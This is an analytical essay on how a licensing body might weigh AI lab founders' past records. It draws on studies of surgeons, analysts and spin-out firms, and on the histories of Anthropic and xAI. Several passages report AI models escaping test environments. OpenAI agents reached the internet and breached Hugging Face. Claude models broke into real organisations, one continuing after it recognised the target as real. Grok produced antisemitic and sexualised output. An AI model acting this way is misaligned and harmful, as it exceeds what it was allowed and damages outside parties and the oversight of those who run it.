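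So evidence that clearly favours the applicant still leaves it more likely than not to fail the standard. A 90 percent chance of meeting the standard means odds of 9 to 1, which would require evidence 21 times as common at capable labs as at incapable ones. It would have to appear at, say, 84 percent of capable labs and only 4 percent of incapable ones. A senior post at OpenAI cannot be that selective, because companies hire senior people for many reasons and plenty of founders who would run a lab badly could list such a post.

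The same rule can be applied to the eight clean years. If a capable lab has a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe and an incapable lab has a 5 percent risk, their chances of getting through those years are 92 percent and 66 percent. The ratio is about 1.4, so the clean record raises the probability that the lab is capable from 30 percent to 37 percent. This assumes the record is the applicant's own. The increase must be smaller when the record belongs to another company where the founder was one of hundreds of employees.

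The result also depends on the share of all new labs that meet the standard. If half did, a ratio of 9 would be enough to reach 90 percent. A licensing body will have no good estimate of that share until it has watched a number of licensed labs for several years, so it should be wary of any application that succeeds only if the share is assumed to be high.

### Founders who share a record

New labs often have several founders from the same company, and applicants may present each founder as a separate reason for confidence. If three founders each brought independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, the ratios would multiply to 8 and the probability would rise from 30 percent to 77 percent. With five such founders, it would rise to 93 percent.

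The records of three founders who worked at OpenAI in the same years are not independent, because they share the organisation's contribution and most of the luck. If the evidence for each founder is that OpenAI avoided a catastrophe, the licensing body has only one piece of evidence, and the probability should stay at 46 percent however many founders cite it.

A licensing body should count the source lab's general record once for the whole application, then give further credit only for what a named founder can show he or she did. It could reasonably add together Murati's insistence on a model review, Lilian Weng's management of the safety systems team and John Schulman's work on training, because these are different pieces of evidence.

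Founders who have worked at more than one lab are easier to judge. Barret Zoph, for example, spent six years as a research scientist at Google before he joined OpenAI, according to Exame's *Executivos deixam startup de Mira Murati e retornam à OpenAI* (2026). If someone handles hazards well under two managements, the person is more likely to be the reason. To judge this, the licensing body would need to know what the founder did at each lab, not just where they worked.

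The same record can also appear in many applications at once. Fortune (2024) named ten researchers who had left OpenAI by that August, including Schulman, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. If all ten had started labs, each could have cited the same years at OpenAI, while OpenAI went on citing them too. The applications themselves would not show the licensing body that it was counting the same evidence repeatedly.

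When several founders come from the same lab, a mistake about that lab distorts the assessment of all of them. If a licensing body gave ten new labs credit because their founders came from OpenAI, which looked safe in 2023, and later learned that OpenAI had been lucky, it would have overrated all ten. Mistakes about ten unrelated founders would tend to cancel out.

If two labs each say that their own founder designed the same test or stopped the same release, the licensing body could compare the claims and ask both founders, or the source lab, who did what. That would be hard with a single applicant, because other people who could claim the credit have no reason to come forward.

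### Which years at OpenAI count

OpenAI's safety work has changed hands so often that its safety record covers several quite different arrangements. The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined as a safety analyst in 2021, took over safety systems from Weng in 2024. In July 2026, as he was leaving, the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a research executive who became vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research lead.

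Some of OpenAI's present safety capability came from outside. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, its head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, arrived from Anthropic in February 2026, so someone who left OpenAI in 2024 can hardly take credit for his work there.

Judging founders only by the years they worked at a lab gives the wrong answer when harm appears long after the decision that caused it. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over the death of her 24-year-old daughter. *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports her allegation that the chatbot encouraged her daughter's suicidal thoughts. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, when Murati, Weng and Schulman all still worked there.

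The allegation is unproven, and the suit may fail. But if a court did find that OpenAI had tested the model too little, the finding would concern a decision made during Murati's tenure, even though the ruling would come years after she left. A licensing body should therefore go by the date of the decision and ask what part the founder played in it. It would also have to accept that a recent record is incomplete, because some of the consequences have not appeared yet.

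Earlier releases raise similar questions. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT being released without any communication with the board. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness. Still, Murati oversaw the launch, and if she wants credit for sending a different model to the safety board, she should expect questions about why the directors heard so little about ChatGPT.

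### Blame for the Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most serious incident in OpenAI's public record, and it happened after most of the founders had left. OpenAI had warnings early enough to act on them. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, the security team closed some of the holes and rebuilt the affected server. Cybersecurity evaluations then resumed, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

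Most of the causes OpenAI gives belong to the organisation part of the model. The company had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all its internal tests. It had built software to monitor the models' written reasoning but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The leaders who handled the outage did not know what their colleagues had seen in May.

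Individual judgement also played a part, most plainly on 27 June. So did chance, since the agents exploited flaws in other companies' software that nobody had known about. But OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, so the old rules had evidently left too much to whoever was on call.

The table shows where the people who might claim OpenAI's record stood when this happened.

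| Person | Time at OpenAI | Position from May to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | 2015 to May 2024 | Had left two years earlier |
| John Schulman | 2015 to August 2024 | Had left almost two years earlier |
| Mira Murati | 2018 to late 2024 | Had left about a year and a half earlier |
| Lilian Weng | 2018 to late 2024, and again from July 2026 | Returned in the month of the breach |
| Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz | An earlier spell, and again from January 2026 | On the staff, with no known part in the evaluations |
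| Johannes Heidecke | From 2021 | Head of safety systems until his departure in July |

Given these dates, a licensing body should not blame Sutskever, Schulman or Murati for the decisions of May to July 2026. Weng came back too late to have shaped the training runs, which began in May and June. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz were OpenAI employees at the time, but so were thousands of other people. If Heidecke founded a lab, the breach would matter more to his application than to any of the others, but the licensing body would first need to find out whether his authority covered internal cybersecurity tests.

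The blame arguably extends to more people. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company "has thrived by trial and error", a method he thinks too dangerous for today's models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that he also cited OpenAI's failure to stop its models going rogue in testing. If he is right about the method, OpenAI was probably using it before 2026, and the people who led the company when it launched ChatGPT and GPT-4 presumably helped establish the habit.

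That seems plausible as history, but it is too vague to count against a particular person. For example, the licensing body could ask when OpenAI first exempted internal tests from its safeguards and who agreed to it. If the exemption dates from 2023, the people who were executives that year owe an explanation for it.

A licensing body should apply whatever rule it adopts to credit as well as blame. A founder who claims partial credit for OpenAI's testing methods cannot disclaim all responsibility for their failures. If her responsibility for OpenAI ended on the day she left, she also cannot take credit for anything the company has done well since, including its decision to publish a long and unflattering account of the breach.

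### Leaving in dissent

Some alumni would say that OpenAI's failures count in their favour because they objected and then resigned. Jan Leike is the clearest case. He ran the Superalignment team with Sutskever, and when he resigned in May 2024 he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). According to The Decoder, he said the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and sometimes had to fight for computing power. He also accused OpenAI of breaking its promise about what share of that computing power the team would get.

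Leike's complaint helps to separate the person's record from the organisation's. If OpenAI gave the team too little computing power, a licensing body should not blame the team's leaders for its unfinished work. It should also be more hesitant to credit them with the company's general record, since by his account they were working against the company's priorities.

Sutskever led the same team, had almost the same information and left in the same week, but he gave the opposite public verdict on OpenAI. He wrote that he was confident the company would build artificial general intelligence that was "both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Murati and others (Hetzner, 2024, *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*).

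One explanation is that departing staff were not free to speak. Hetzner also reports that OpenAI's exit agreements forbade former employees to criticise the company, or they would lose their vested shares. Sutskever testified in 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so he had a great deal to lose. Whether or not such an agreement bound him, a licensing body should not read much into a polite farewell or assume that alumni who left quietly were content. Open criticism is more informative because former employees could lose their shares for it.

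Sutskever's more important act of dissent was the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Nothing said at the time showed that it was a safety decision, but he later testified in the Musk case that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence. Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* reports that Sutskever spent about a year collecting evidence for the board of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", which resulted in a 52-page document.

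This is some evidence of judgement. Sutskever identified what he saw as a danger in how the company was run, documented it, and acted on it, losing his board seat as a result. Others who knew the company well described much the same problem. According to Fortune (2026), Helen Toner, another director, testified that the board's concerns included Altman's candour and his resistance to its oversight. Murati, who had discussed Altman's behaviour with Sutskever at length, testified that Altman told different people opposite things. The three had talked to one another, so their accounts are not fully independent, and the jury found against Musk. But a complaint about honesty can also be a complaint about safety, because a safety board is of little use if executives receive false information about what it has approved.

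The episode suggests that Sutskever is not good at running an organisation. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) reports that hundreds of employees threatened to resign and Microsoft moved to hire Altman, while Sutskever avoided the internet and was largely unaware of this. Within days he had signed a petition for Altman's return. He later acknowledged that the process "seemed rushed", and said he changed his mind because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed. Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026) reports Murati's complaint that there had been no transition plan.

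A safe lab has to be able to take a drastic step for good reasons and still be functioning the following week, which OpenAI's board could not do. That takes preparation, allies among the staff and a credible explanation ready on the day. In fairness, Sutskever was one of several directors and had never run a company. He may have learned from the failure, but an application would have to show that he had.

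The two cases are compatible, because they concern different abilities. Suppose, again for illustration, that half of all new labs have leaders with good judgement about danger, that 60 percent have leaders who can run a safe organisation, and that the two are unrelated. Then 30 percent have both. If people with good judgement are three times as likely as those without it to resign at a personal sacrifice, such a resignation raises the chance of good judgement from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance that the lab has both from 30 to 45 percent. Even a resignation that proved good judgement would raise the chance of both only to 60 percent, because it would not show whether the leaders can run a safe organisation.

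The details of a protest matter more than the fact of it. A licensing body should ask what the founder objected to, whether they put the objection in writing before resigning, what remedy they proposed and whether later events supported the warning. Leike's complaint about computing power is strong evidence by this standard, because OpenAI's own records could confirm or refute it. General criticism from a competitor is weak evidence. The Indian Express' *‘Grok hasn’t driven anyone to suicide, ChatGPT has’* points out that Musk attacked OpenAI's safety in a deposition released a few weeks after his own company's chatbot had flooded X with non-consensual nude images.

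Robinson's resignation raises a more awkward problem for every founder who has worked at an AI lab. He called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but still thought the company was failing. He wants AI developers to work as nuclear plants do, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, using more outside testers and improving its monitoring.

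If Robinson is right, even an excellent record at OpenAI shows only that a founder did well at a lab that had not mastered the most important skill. The founder may have seen that the skill was missing, and may even have resigned over it, without ever having worked anywhere that had it. A licensing body might then learn more by examining the new lab's first hires from nuclear power or aviation than by examining its founders' years at OpenAI.

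## How far performance moves with people

Even if a licensing body has isolated a founder's own contribution to her old lab's record and is satisfied that she judged dangers well there, it still has to predict how well her new lab will handle them. Nobody appears to have measured how far such performance carries over between AI labs, but researchers have followed surgeons, financial analysts, engineers and lawyers from one organisation to another. Most of these studies are only indirect evidence about safety, because they measure professional performance, innovation or firm survival. The exception is a study of heart surgeons, which measured patient deaths.

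### Heart surgeons at several hospitals

Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, studied every coronary bypass patient in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995, covering more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In an average quarter, about 30 percent of the surgeons worked at more than one hospital, while the nurses, technicians and equipment generally stayed at one. Huckman and Pisano could therefore compare the same surgeon in different surroundings at almost the same time. The effect of surroundings is harder to isolate in studies of people who change jobs, because those people have also gained experience in the meantime.

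Surgeons who operate more often tend to lose fewer patients. Huckman and Pisano tested whether practice at one hospital helps at another by separating each surgeon's operations in the previous quarter into those at the patient's hospital and those elsewhere. They adjusted for how ill each patient was. About 18 more operations at the same hospital were associated with a 0.34 percentage point lower chance of death, compared with a typical risk of 1.8 percent. Ten more operations at other hospitals were associated with a fall of 0.01 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Adjusting for the past death rates of the surgeon and the hospital hardly changed the result. A revised version of this 2003 paper appeared as Huckman and Pisano (2006), *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*.

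The benefit of extra practice stayed at the hospital where the surgeon gained it, although a surgeon presumably has the same dexterity and training everywhere. Huckman and Pisano considered two explanations. A surgeon gets to know a hospital's staff, equipment and procedures, and a busy surgeon may also have enough influence to demand its best nurses and anaesthetists. They measured influence by the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations. Including this share in the model reduced the estimated effect of local practice by about a fifth, which suggests that familiarity matters more. But the measures of local practice and influence overlap, and with both in the model the difference between the effects of local and outside practice was no longer statistically significant by the usual standards.

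The founder of a new lab has a lot of influence, but her colleagues, tools and procedures are all new. Based on the evidence about surgeons, a licensing body should expect her to do worse at first than she did at the source lab, even if she is as skilled as ever. The comparison is imperfect because a surgeon joins a hospital that already works, while a founder chooses her staff and designs the procedures. That freedom might help her settle in faster, but it also means that for a while there may be no working procedures to get used to.

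Huckman and Pisano estimated that if surgeons who split their time between hospitals had done all their operations at their main one, Pennsylvania would have had about 12 fewer deaths a year, out of 598. The estimate assumes that surgeons and hospitals were otherwise equally good. Similarly, a lab should probably get less credit for a safety chief who also works for two other companies than it would if she worked there full time.

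### Analysts who changed banks

Most founders leave the source lab altogether, so they are more like employees who change jobs. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) studied star security analysts, who research companies and advise investors on their shares. The data cover analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996, according to an earlier draft by Groysberg and Nanda.

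The star analysts who changed employers did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. It was steepest for those who moved alone and those who joined a less capable firm. Analysts who moved between equally capable firms did worse for two years. Those who brought teammates, or joined a more capable firm, had no significant decline.

Some of the drop could be regression to the mean, but that alone wouldn't explain why stars who moved with colleagues did better than those who moved alone. The colleagues may not explain the whole difference either, because the moves weren't random. A bank that hires a whole team probably thinks unusually highly of it and may give it more support.

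The finding still gives a licensing body reason to ask which colleagues came with a founder. A founder who leaves a large lab alone for a company with no security department is in a position much like that of the analysts whose performance fell most. Her prospects are better if she brings six people who have already investigated incidents together. Thinking Machines, for example, could say how many of Lilian Weng's former safety staff at OpenAI followed her there, and how many stayed when she went back.

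### Companies founded by former employees

Studies of whole companies come closer to a new lab's situation, because the companies' founders also had to build an organisation. In many industries, firms started by former employees of an established competitor outperform other start-ups.

Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues (2004), in *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance*, studied makers of computer disk drives from 1977 to 1997. Of the 153 companies that entered the industry, 40 were spin-outs, which had at least one founder who had worked for an existing disk-drive maker in the previous year. The spin-outs survived at a higher rate than any other kind of entrant. They also had better technology than start-ups founded by industry outsiders. Agarwal and colleagues compared the storage density of each company's drives with the best on the market, giving a score of 1 to a company that matched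 the best in everything it made. The average was 0.44, and the spin-outs scored about 0.14 higher than the outsiders' start-ups after adjustment for size, age and market conditions.

A spin-out's score also rose with the score of the firm its founders had left, but only by 0.15 for each point. If one established firm was 0.20 ahead of another, its spin-outs would be about 0.03 ahead on average. This is the closest these studies come to measuring how much performance spin-outs inherit, and it is slightly below the one-fifth used earlier to illustrate how much of a founder's lead might survive the move. A licensing body shouldn't adopt either number, since storage density has little to do with restraint, but the disk-drive figure suggests that one-fifth wasn't unfairly low.

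Founders may have brought a good deal with them despite the low figure. Only 4 of the 40 spin-outs started with a lower technology score than the firm their founders had left. Some founders took ideas that their employers had refused to use. Disaffected employees of two large manufacturers, for instance, founded Conner Peripherals after those manufacturers had developed a 3.5-inch drive and decided against selling it. A safety researcher might likewise leave with a good procedure that her old lab rejected. The old lab's record would then understate what she could bring, though she would need drafts, memos or former colleagues to confirm that the procedure was hers.

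Agarwal and colleagues also looked at ventures backed by an existing disk-drive maker, such as subsidiaries and joint ventures. These had good technology but no clear advantage in survival. The result is weak evidence against relying on a parent, because the ventures were few and their arrangements quite different, but it suggests that a parent's knowledge doesn't guarantee a venture's success.

The study's main weakness is that founders were self-selected. All of them had held senior jobs, and they may have been better engineers than the outsiders before they learned anything from their employers. The data did not allow a close comparison of individual founders, so the effects of talent and inherited knowledge cannot be separated. *Entry by Spinoffs* (Klepper and Sleeper, 2005) examined all the companies that entered the laser industry from its start to 1994 and similarly found that spin-outs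 inherit knowledge that shapes what kind of company they are when founded.

The advantage may not last. Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, used an annual directory to trace 513 law partnerships in Silicon Valley between 1946 and 1996. At 137 of them, at least one founder had worked at another local firm within the previous three years. His coefficients imply that during their first six years, these alumni firms had a yearly failure rate about 38 percent lower than that of other new firms. After that he found no significant difference, although fewer firms were left to compare.

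Phillips counted a firm as failed if it disappeared from the directory or shrank to a single lawyer, so an orderly closure counted the same as a collapse. He also had no measure of malpractice. Using business survival as evidence about safety is a problem more generally, because a careful AI lab might go bankrupt after delaying a release while a reckless one survives on the revenue from releasing early.

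Phillips also found that a law firm's failure rate rose about fourfold immediately after someone left to start a competitor, then declined gradually. He allowed for ordinary departures at the same rank, but some lawyers may have left because they could see that their firm was in trouble. If the loss of knowledge explains even part of the effect, a licensing body that credits a new lab with skills its founders learned at OpenAI should also ask whether OpenAI still has enough people with those skills.

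### Bad records and good ones

A founder's own misconduct should probably count for more than her former employer's good name, at least if serious misconduct is rare among people who would run a safe lab. Suppose that 30 percent of new labs meet the licensing standard, and that 2 percent of founders who would run a safe lab have a documented case of hiding a safety problem, compared with 10 percent of those who would run an unsafe one. A documented case then lowers a lab's probability of meeting the standard to about 8 percent. Having no documented case raises it only to about 32 percent, because most founders who would run an unsafe lab don't have one either.

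These percentages are invented. None of the studies above followed people with proven misconduct, but two of them partly test whether a bad record carries over to a new organization.

Among the law firms, a firm's bad record carried over quite strongly to new firms founded by its alumni. Alumni firms whose founders had come from a firm that failed within the previous three years were about twice as likely as other alumni firms to fail in any given year. Phillips's preferred explanation is that these founders take poor routines with them, or have few clients and contacts to take. Of these, only poor routines might be relevant to safety. He also considered whether the upheaval of the departure had caused both firms to fail, but then the new firms should have failed mostly while they were young, and they did not.

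Given that result, a licensing body should look closely at founders from a lab with serious safety failures. But the result should not automatically count against someone like Jan Leike, who left OpenAI after objecting to its priorities, because Phillips knew where the lawyers had worked but not whether they had defended or opposed their old firm's routines.

Among the surgeons, a bad personal record had a surprisingly weak effect. In Huckman and Pisano's model, a surgeon whose death rate in the previous quarter was 4.5 percentage points higher, a typical amount of variation, had only about 6 percent higher odds of losing the next patient. That would raise a patient's risk of death from 1.8 percent to about 1.9 percent. When they allowed for lasting differences between hospitals, the surgeon's past death rate had no predictive value, so some of the apparent differences between surgeons may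 have been due to their hospitals.

Chance is probably most of the explanation. A surgeon in the study performed about 30 operations a quarter, and about 3 percent of patients died. That is about one death a quarter, so one more would double the surgeon's rate. Huckman and Pisano give an extreme example of a surgeon with a death rate of 0.7 percent at one hospital (one death in 143 operations) and 6.8 percent at another (five in 74).

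A licensing body should therefore distinguish between a bad outcome and bad conduct. If a model escaped its test environment while a founder was in charge, she may have been careless or unlucky, and one incident isn't enough to tell which. If she knew about the escape and told the board that nothing had happened, luck cannot explain the false report. Pressure within the organisation might partly explain it, for instance if managers punished everyone who brought bad news. But she would be asking for permission to run an organisation herself, and would need to show why she wouldn't make false reports there.

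Even this limited claim depends on someone having documented the misconduct, and an applicant's file may be clean only because a previous employer kept poor records.

### What stays behind

How much a person's performance drops after a move depends on how much of the work they can do alone. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When 'Stars' Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* cites hair stylists, massage therapists and restaurant chefs as workers who can take their expertise and customers with them. A bypass surgeon, however, needs an operating team and a heart-lung machine. Safety work at an AI lab is closer to surgery than to hairdressing, because it depends on other people, specialised tools and the organisation's established routines.

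Some of what people know is useful only in combination with what their colleagues know. Huckman and Pisano cite research on surgical teams that work together so well they hardly need to speak during an operation. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that the people who have it could not write it all down. A team member who joins another hospital brings only her part of it, and her new colleagues lack the rest. This may be why the analysts who moved with their teams did better.

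A transplanted team has a drawback, however. Other research that Huckman and Pisano cite suggests that familiarity improves a team's performance at first, but that teams begin to do worse after a very long time together. People who have spent years at the same AI lab may also share its blind spots. A new lab might benefit from adding someone from another lab or industry to the team.

Tools mostly stay at the source lab when a founder leaves. The lab owns its monitoring software, test questions and incident database, and she cannot lawfully take copies. She can remember what a good tool did and commission a new one, which saves her some mistakes, but it takes time to build the tool and more time to learn which of its alarms to ignore.

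The broad form of a firm's routines can move with its people, especially senior people. Phillips found that new law firms founded by former name partners, the lawyers whose names appear in a firm's title, were more like the founders' old firms than those started by other alumni. Their ratio of junior lawyers to partners was closer to the old firm's, and they offered more of the same services. They also failed less often than firms founded by former junior lawyers.

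The benefit of seniority shrank as the old firm got larger, and Phillips' coefficients imply that it disappeared once the old firm had around 50 lawyers. He argues that senior people at large firms have absorbed complicated routines that do not suit a small one. OpenAI has thousands of employees, and a former executive might copy its style of review process to a new lab, setting up five committees with the same four people on each. The process would look reassuring in an application but provide hardly any independent scrutiny.

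Founders can bring bad habits to a new firm as well as useful ones. In the same population of law firms, women's chances of advancement at a new firm were linked to the gender hierarchy at the firm its founders had left. This finding is closer to safety culture than the survival figures are, because it concerns how people treat one another when no written procedure covers the situation. It suggests that founders may reproduce familiar priorities, perhaps unintentionally.

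A lab that recruits founders from several companies has more routines to choose from but has to decide between them. Phillips found that alumni firms with founders from more than one local firm failed more than twice as often as those with a single origin. The result rests on only 19 firms and is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Still, a licensing body could ask such a lab whose incident procedure it uses, and whether everyone there would give the same answer during an incident.

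A new lab could also hire experienced safety staff instead of relying on its founders. Agarwal and colleagues argue that founders pass on knowledge better than hires do, because founders see the whole company, can change how it works and have no reason to withhold what they know. This is plausible and fits their finding that spin-outs had better technology than other start-ups. But they did not test the argument directly, because they had no data on whom the other start-ups hired. A skilled head of security with real authority may well do more for a lab's safety than a founder who once sat on a safety committee.

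### Deciding whether to halt a training run

Suppose a new lab is three weeks into training its first frontier model. During a routine test, an intermediate version of the model finds a way to send a message outside its closed environment. Halting the run would leave thousands of expensive chips idle and might delay a release that investors expect. One of the founders handled a similar scare at her old lab.

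For the lab to respond well, someone has to notice the message, realise that it matters, and reach a person who has the authority to stop the run. That person then has to stop it and keep it stopped until the cause is clear. The founder can help with each step, but much more with some than with others.

| Step | What the founder can bring | What the lab has to build |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the sign | Knowledge of which behaviour came before past incidents | Monitoring software, regular tests during training, and staff who read the results |
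| Judge how serious it is | Experience of real and false alarms | Records of how this model normally behaves |
| Reach someone with authority | An idea of how the rule should work | A written rule, a rota and a deputy for every shift |
| Stop the run | Familiarity with what can go wrong when a run stops | Saved copies of the model, a way to cut its network access, and practice in using both |
| Keep it stopped | Willingness to accept a delay, and some credibility with investors | Conditions for restarting, enough cash to wait, and directors who can overrule the chief executive |

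The founder's judgement will matter only if the rest of the process works. If each of the five steps independently has a 70 percent chance of success, the whole response succeeds about 17 percent of the time. Raising the founder's chance of a correct judgement to 95 percent increases that figure to only 23 percent, while raising all five steps to 95 percent increases it to 77 percent. The steps are not fully independent, since a good founder would probably improve several of them, but she would do so through what she built after she arrived.

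The third step depends on clear rules about who can stop a run, and OpenAI tightened its own only after the Hugging Face breach. Sutskever, Schulman and Murati had left by then, so they never worked under the new rules there. Any founder can read OpenAI's published account of the incident, so a licensing body has no reason to give alumni extra credit for knowing what it contains.

The licensing body could learn more from a drill. It might give the lab a simulated alert late on a Saturday, while the experienced founder is on a flight, and record how long the staff take to stop a small test run. The drill would show whether the founder had passed on what she knew to the staff who would have to act without her. It would not reproduce the pressure of a real launch, when a halt could cost millions of dollars.

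## How Anthropic, xAI and Inflection turned out

Three labs started with well-known alumni of other companies but no record of their own. Anthropic began in 2021 with staff from OpenAI, Inflection in 2022 under a co-founder of DeepMind, and xAI in 2023 with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. None of them needed a licence, but they now have enough history for a rough test of what a licensing body might have predicted from the information available at the start, and whether it would have been right.

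### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders had done more safety work than those of most new labs. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research and his sister Daniela its vice president of safety and policy, and at least nine colleagues left with them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Anthropic (2021) listed seven pieces of the team's earlier research when it announced its first funding round. About half dealt with safety or with how models work internally, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a catalogue of ways AI systems might cause accidents. The others, such as GPT-3, were more about making models larger and more capable.

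The founders had also left OpenAI in dissent, and Built In's *Anthropic* reports that they thought it was not committed enough to safety. A licensing body in 2021 could therefore have given them credit for a senior safety post, published safety research, resigning on principle and moving as a team. It could reasonably have predicted that Anthropic would be better than most labs at studying dangers and writing procedures. But it would have had little evidence of whether the founders would hold back a model if doing so would badly hurt their company.

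The prediction about procedures came true. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) assigned models to safety levels, each with its own requirements for security and testing. The company promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it could build a more capable model but could not yet meet the requirements for it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks provided a foundation for the AI laws in California, New York and the EU. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its third level of safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

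Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that promise with commitments to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on competitors. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such a case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

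Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) adds that its tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements by itself. These are serious reasons, but most were foreseeable in 2023. In its original policy, Anthropic even said that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose the same risk.

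In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken a promise, and that some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. The new policy does require regular public reports on risk, with outside review in certain cases, and in it Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had publicly faced a choice between pausing and falling behind, so nobody learned whether it would have kept that promise. By the end of May 2026, it had issued three further versions of the policy. A licensing body that relied on any of them would have had to write that version's terms into the licence.

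The worst known failures came to light in July 2026. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests for signs that a model had reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The prompts told each model that it was attacking a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left the internet open to it.

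Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data, and continued after identifying the company as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, stopped on its own after identifying its target as real.

Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of the intrusions, began notifying the three organisations four days later, and published its account three days after that. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions, which Chan (2026) put in the headline of *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some training and tightened its security. Anthropic responded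 well once it knew of the problem. But the earliest intrusion dated from April, and Anthropic concedes that checking the internet connections beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, might have prevented it.

OpenAI had made a similar mistake before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's founders are very unlikely to have brought the habit from OpenAI, since they left in 2020 and Anthropic ran its first cybersecurity tests in 2025. Both labs probably underestimated the danger of a test whose targets were supposed to be fictional. Even someone who studied the founders' records thoroughly in 2021 would not have predicted this mistake.

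### xAI

In July 2023, Elon Musk announced xAI, with himself as leader of a team from DeepMind, Microsoft, Tesla and elsewhere (McBride, 2023). The company's website, which Fast Company quoted, listed ten achievements from the team's past work, including GPT-4 and several methods that AI researchers use every day. Only the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to trick a model into making mistakes, had an obvious connection with safety.

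Fortune (2023) profiled xAI's early staff, who were mostly researchers and engineers. Press accounts mention no safety post among the founders, but Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, advised the lab. Musk had served on OpenAI's first board, invested early in DeepMind and warned for years about the dangers of AI (Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*).

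A licensing body that judged new labs by where their founders had worked would have rated xAI at least as highly as Anthropic, because xAI's founders came from more of the source labs. If it had looked instead at what each founder had done about safety, it would have found much less to credit at xAI. It would then have had to decide how far to trust Musk's warnings and whether an adviser could overrule him.

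In February 2025, 19 months after its launch, xAI (2025) published a draft safety framework. The draft applied only to models not yet in development, although Grok, the company's chatbot, had been available since late 2023. xAI promised an update within three months, but Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that it missed this deadline. It published the finished version on 20 August, 102 days late. In that version, xAI (2025) describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which does not commit the company to using them.

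In July 2025, while the framework was overdue, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on X. xAI apologised and blamed a code change that had been live for about 16 hours. In January 2026, Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including minors, on a large scale. xAI had clear warning, since Çelebi had mentioned a report in May 2025 that Grok would undress women in photographs on request. The images spread within days of a new framework in which xAI (2025) listed the potential for abuse among the three kinds of behaviour it assesses.

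The image failure is stronger evidence of weak safety capability than the coding error, which could have happened at any company. A competent safety team would have tested for an abuse that journalists had already described. At least six of the twelve founders had left by February 2026, when SpaceX bought xAI, so the company had lost much of the talent that a licensing body might have credited in 2023.

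### Inflection
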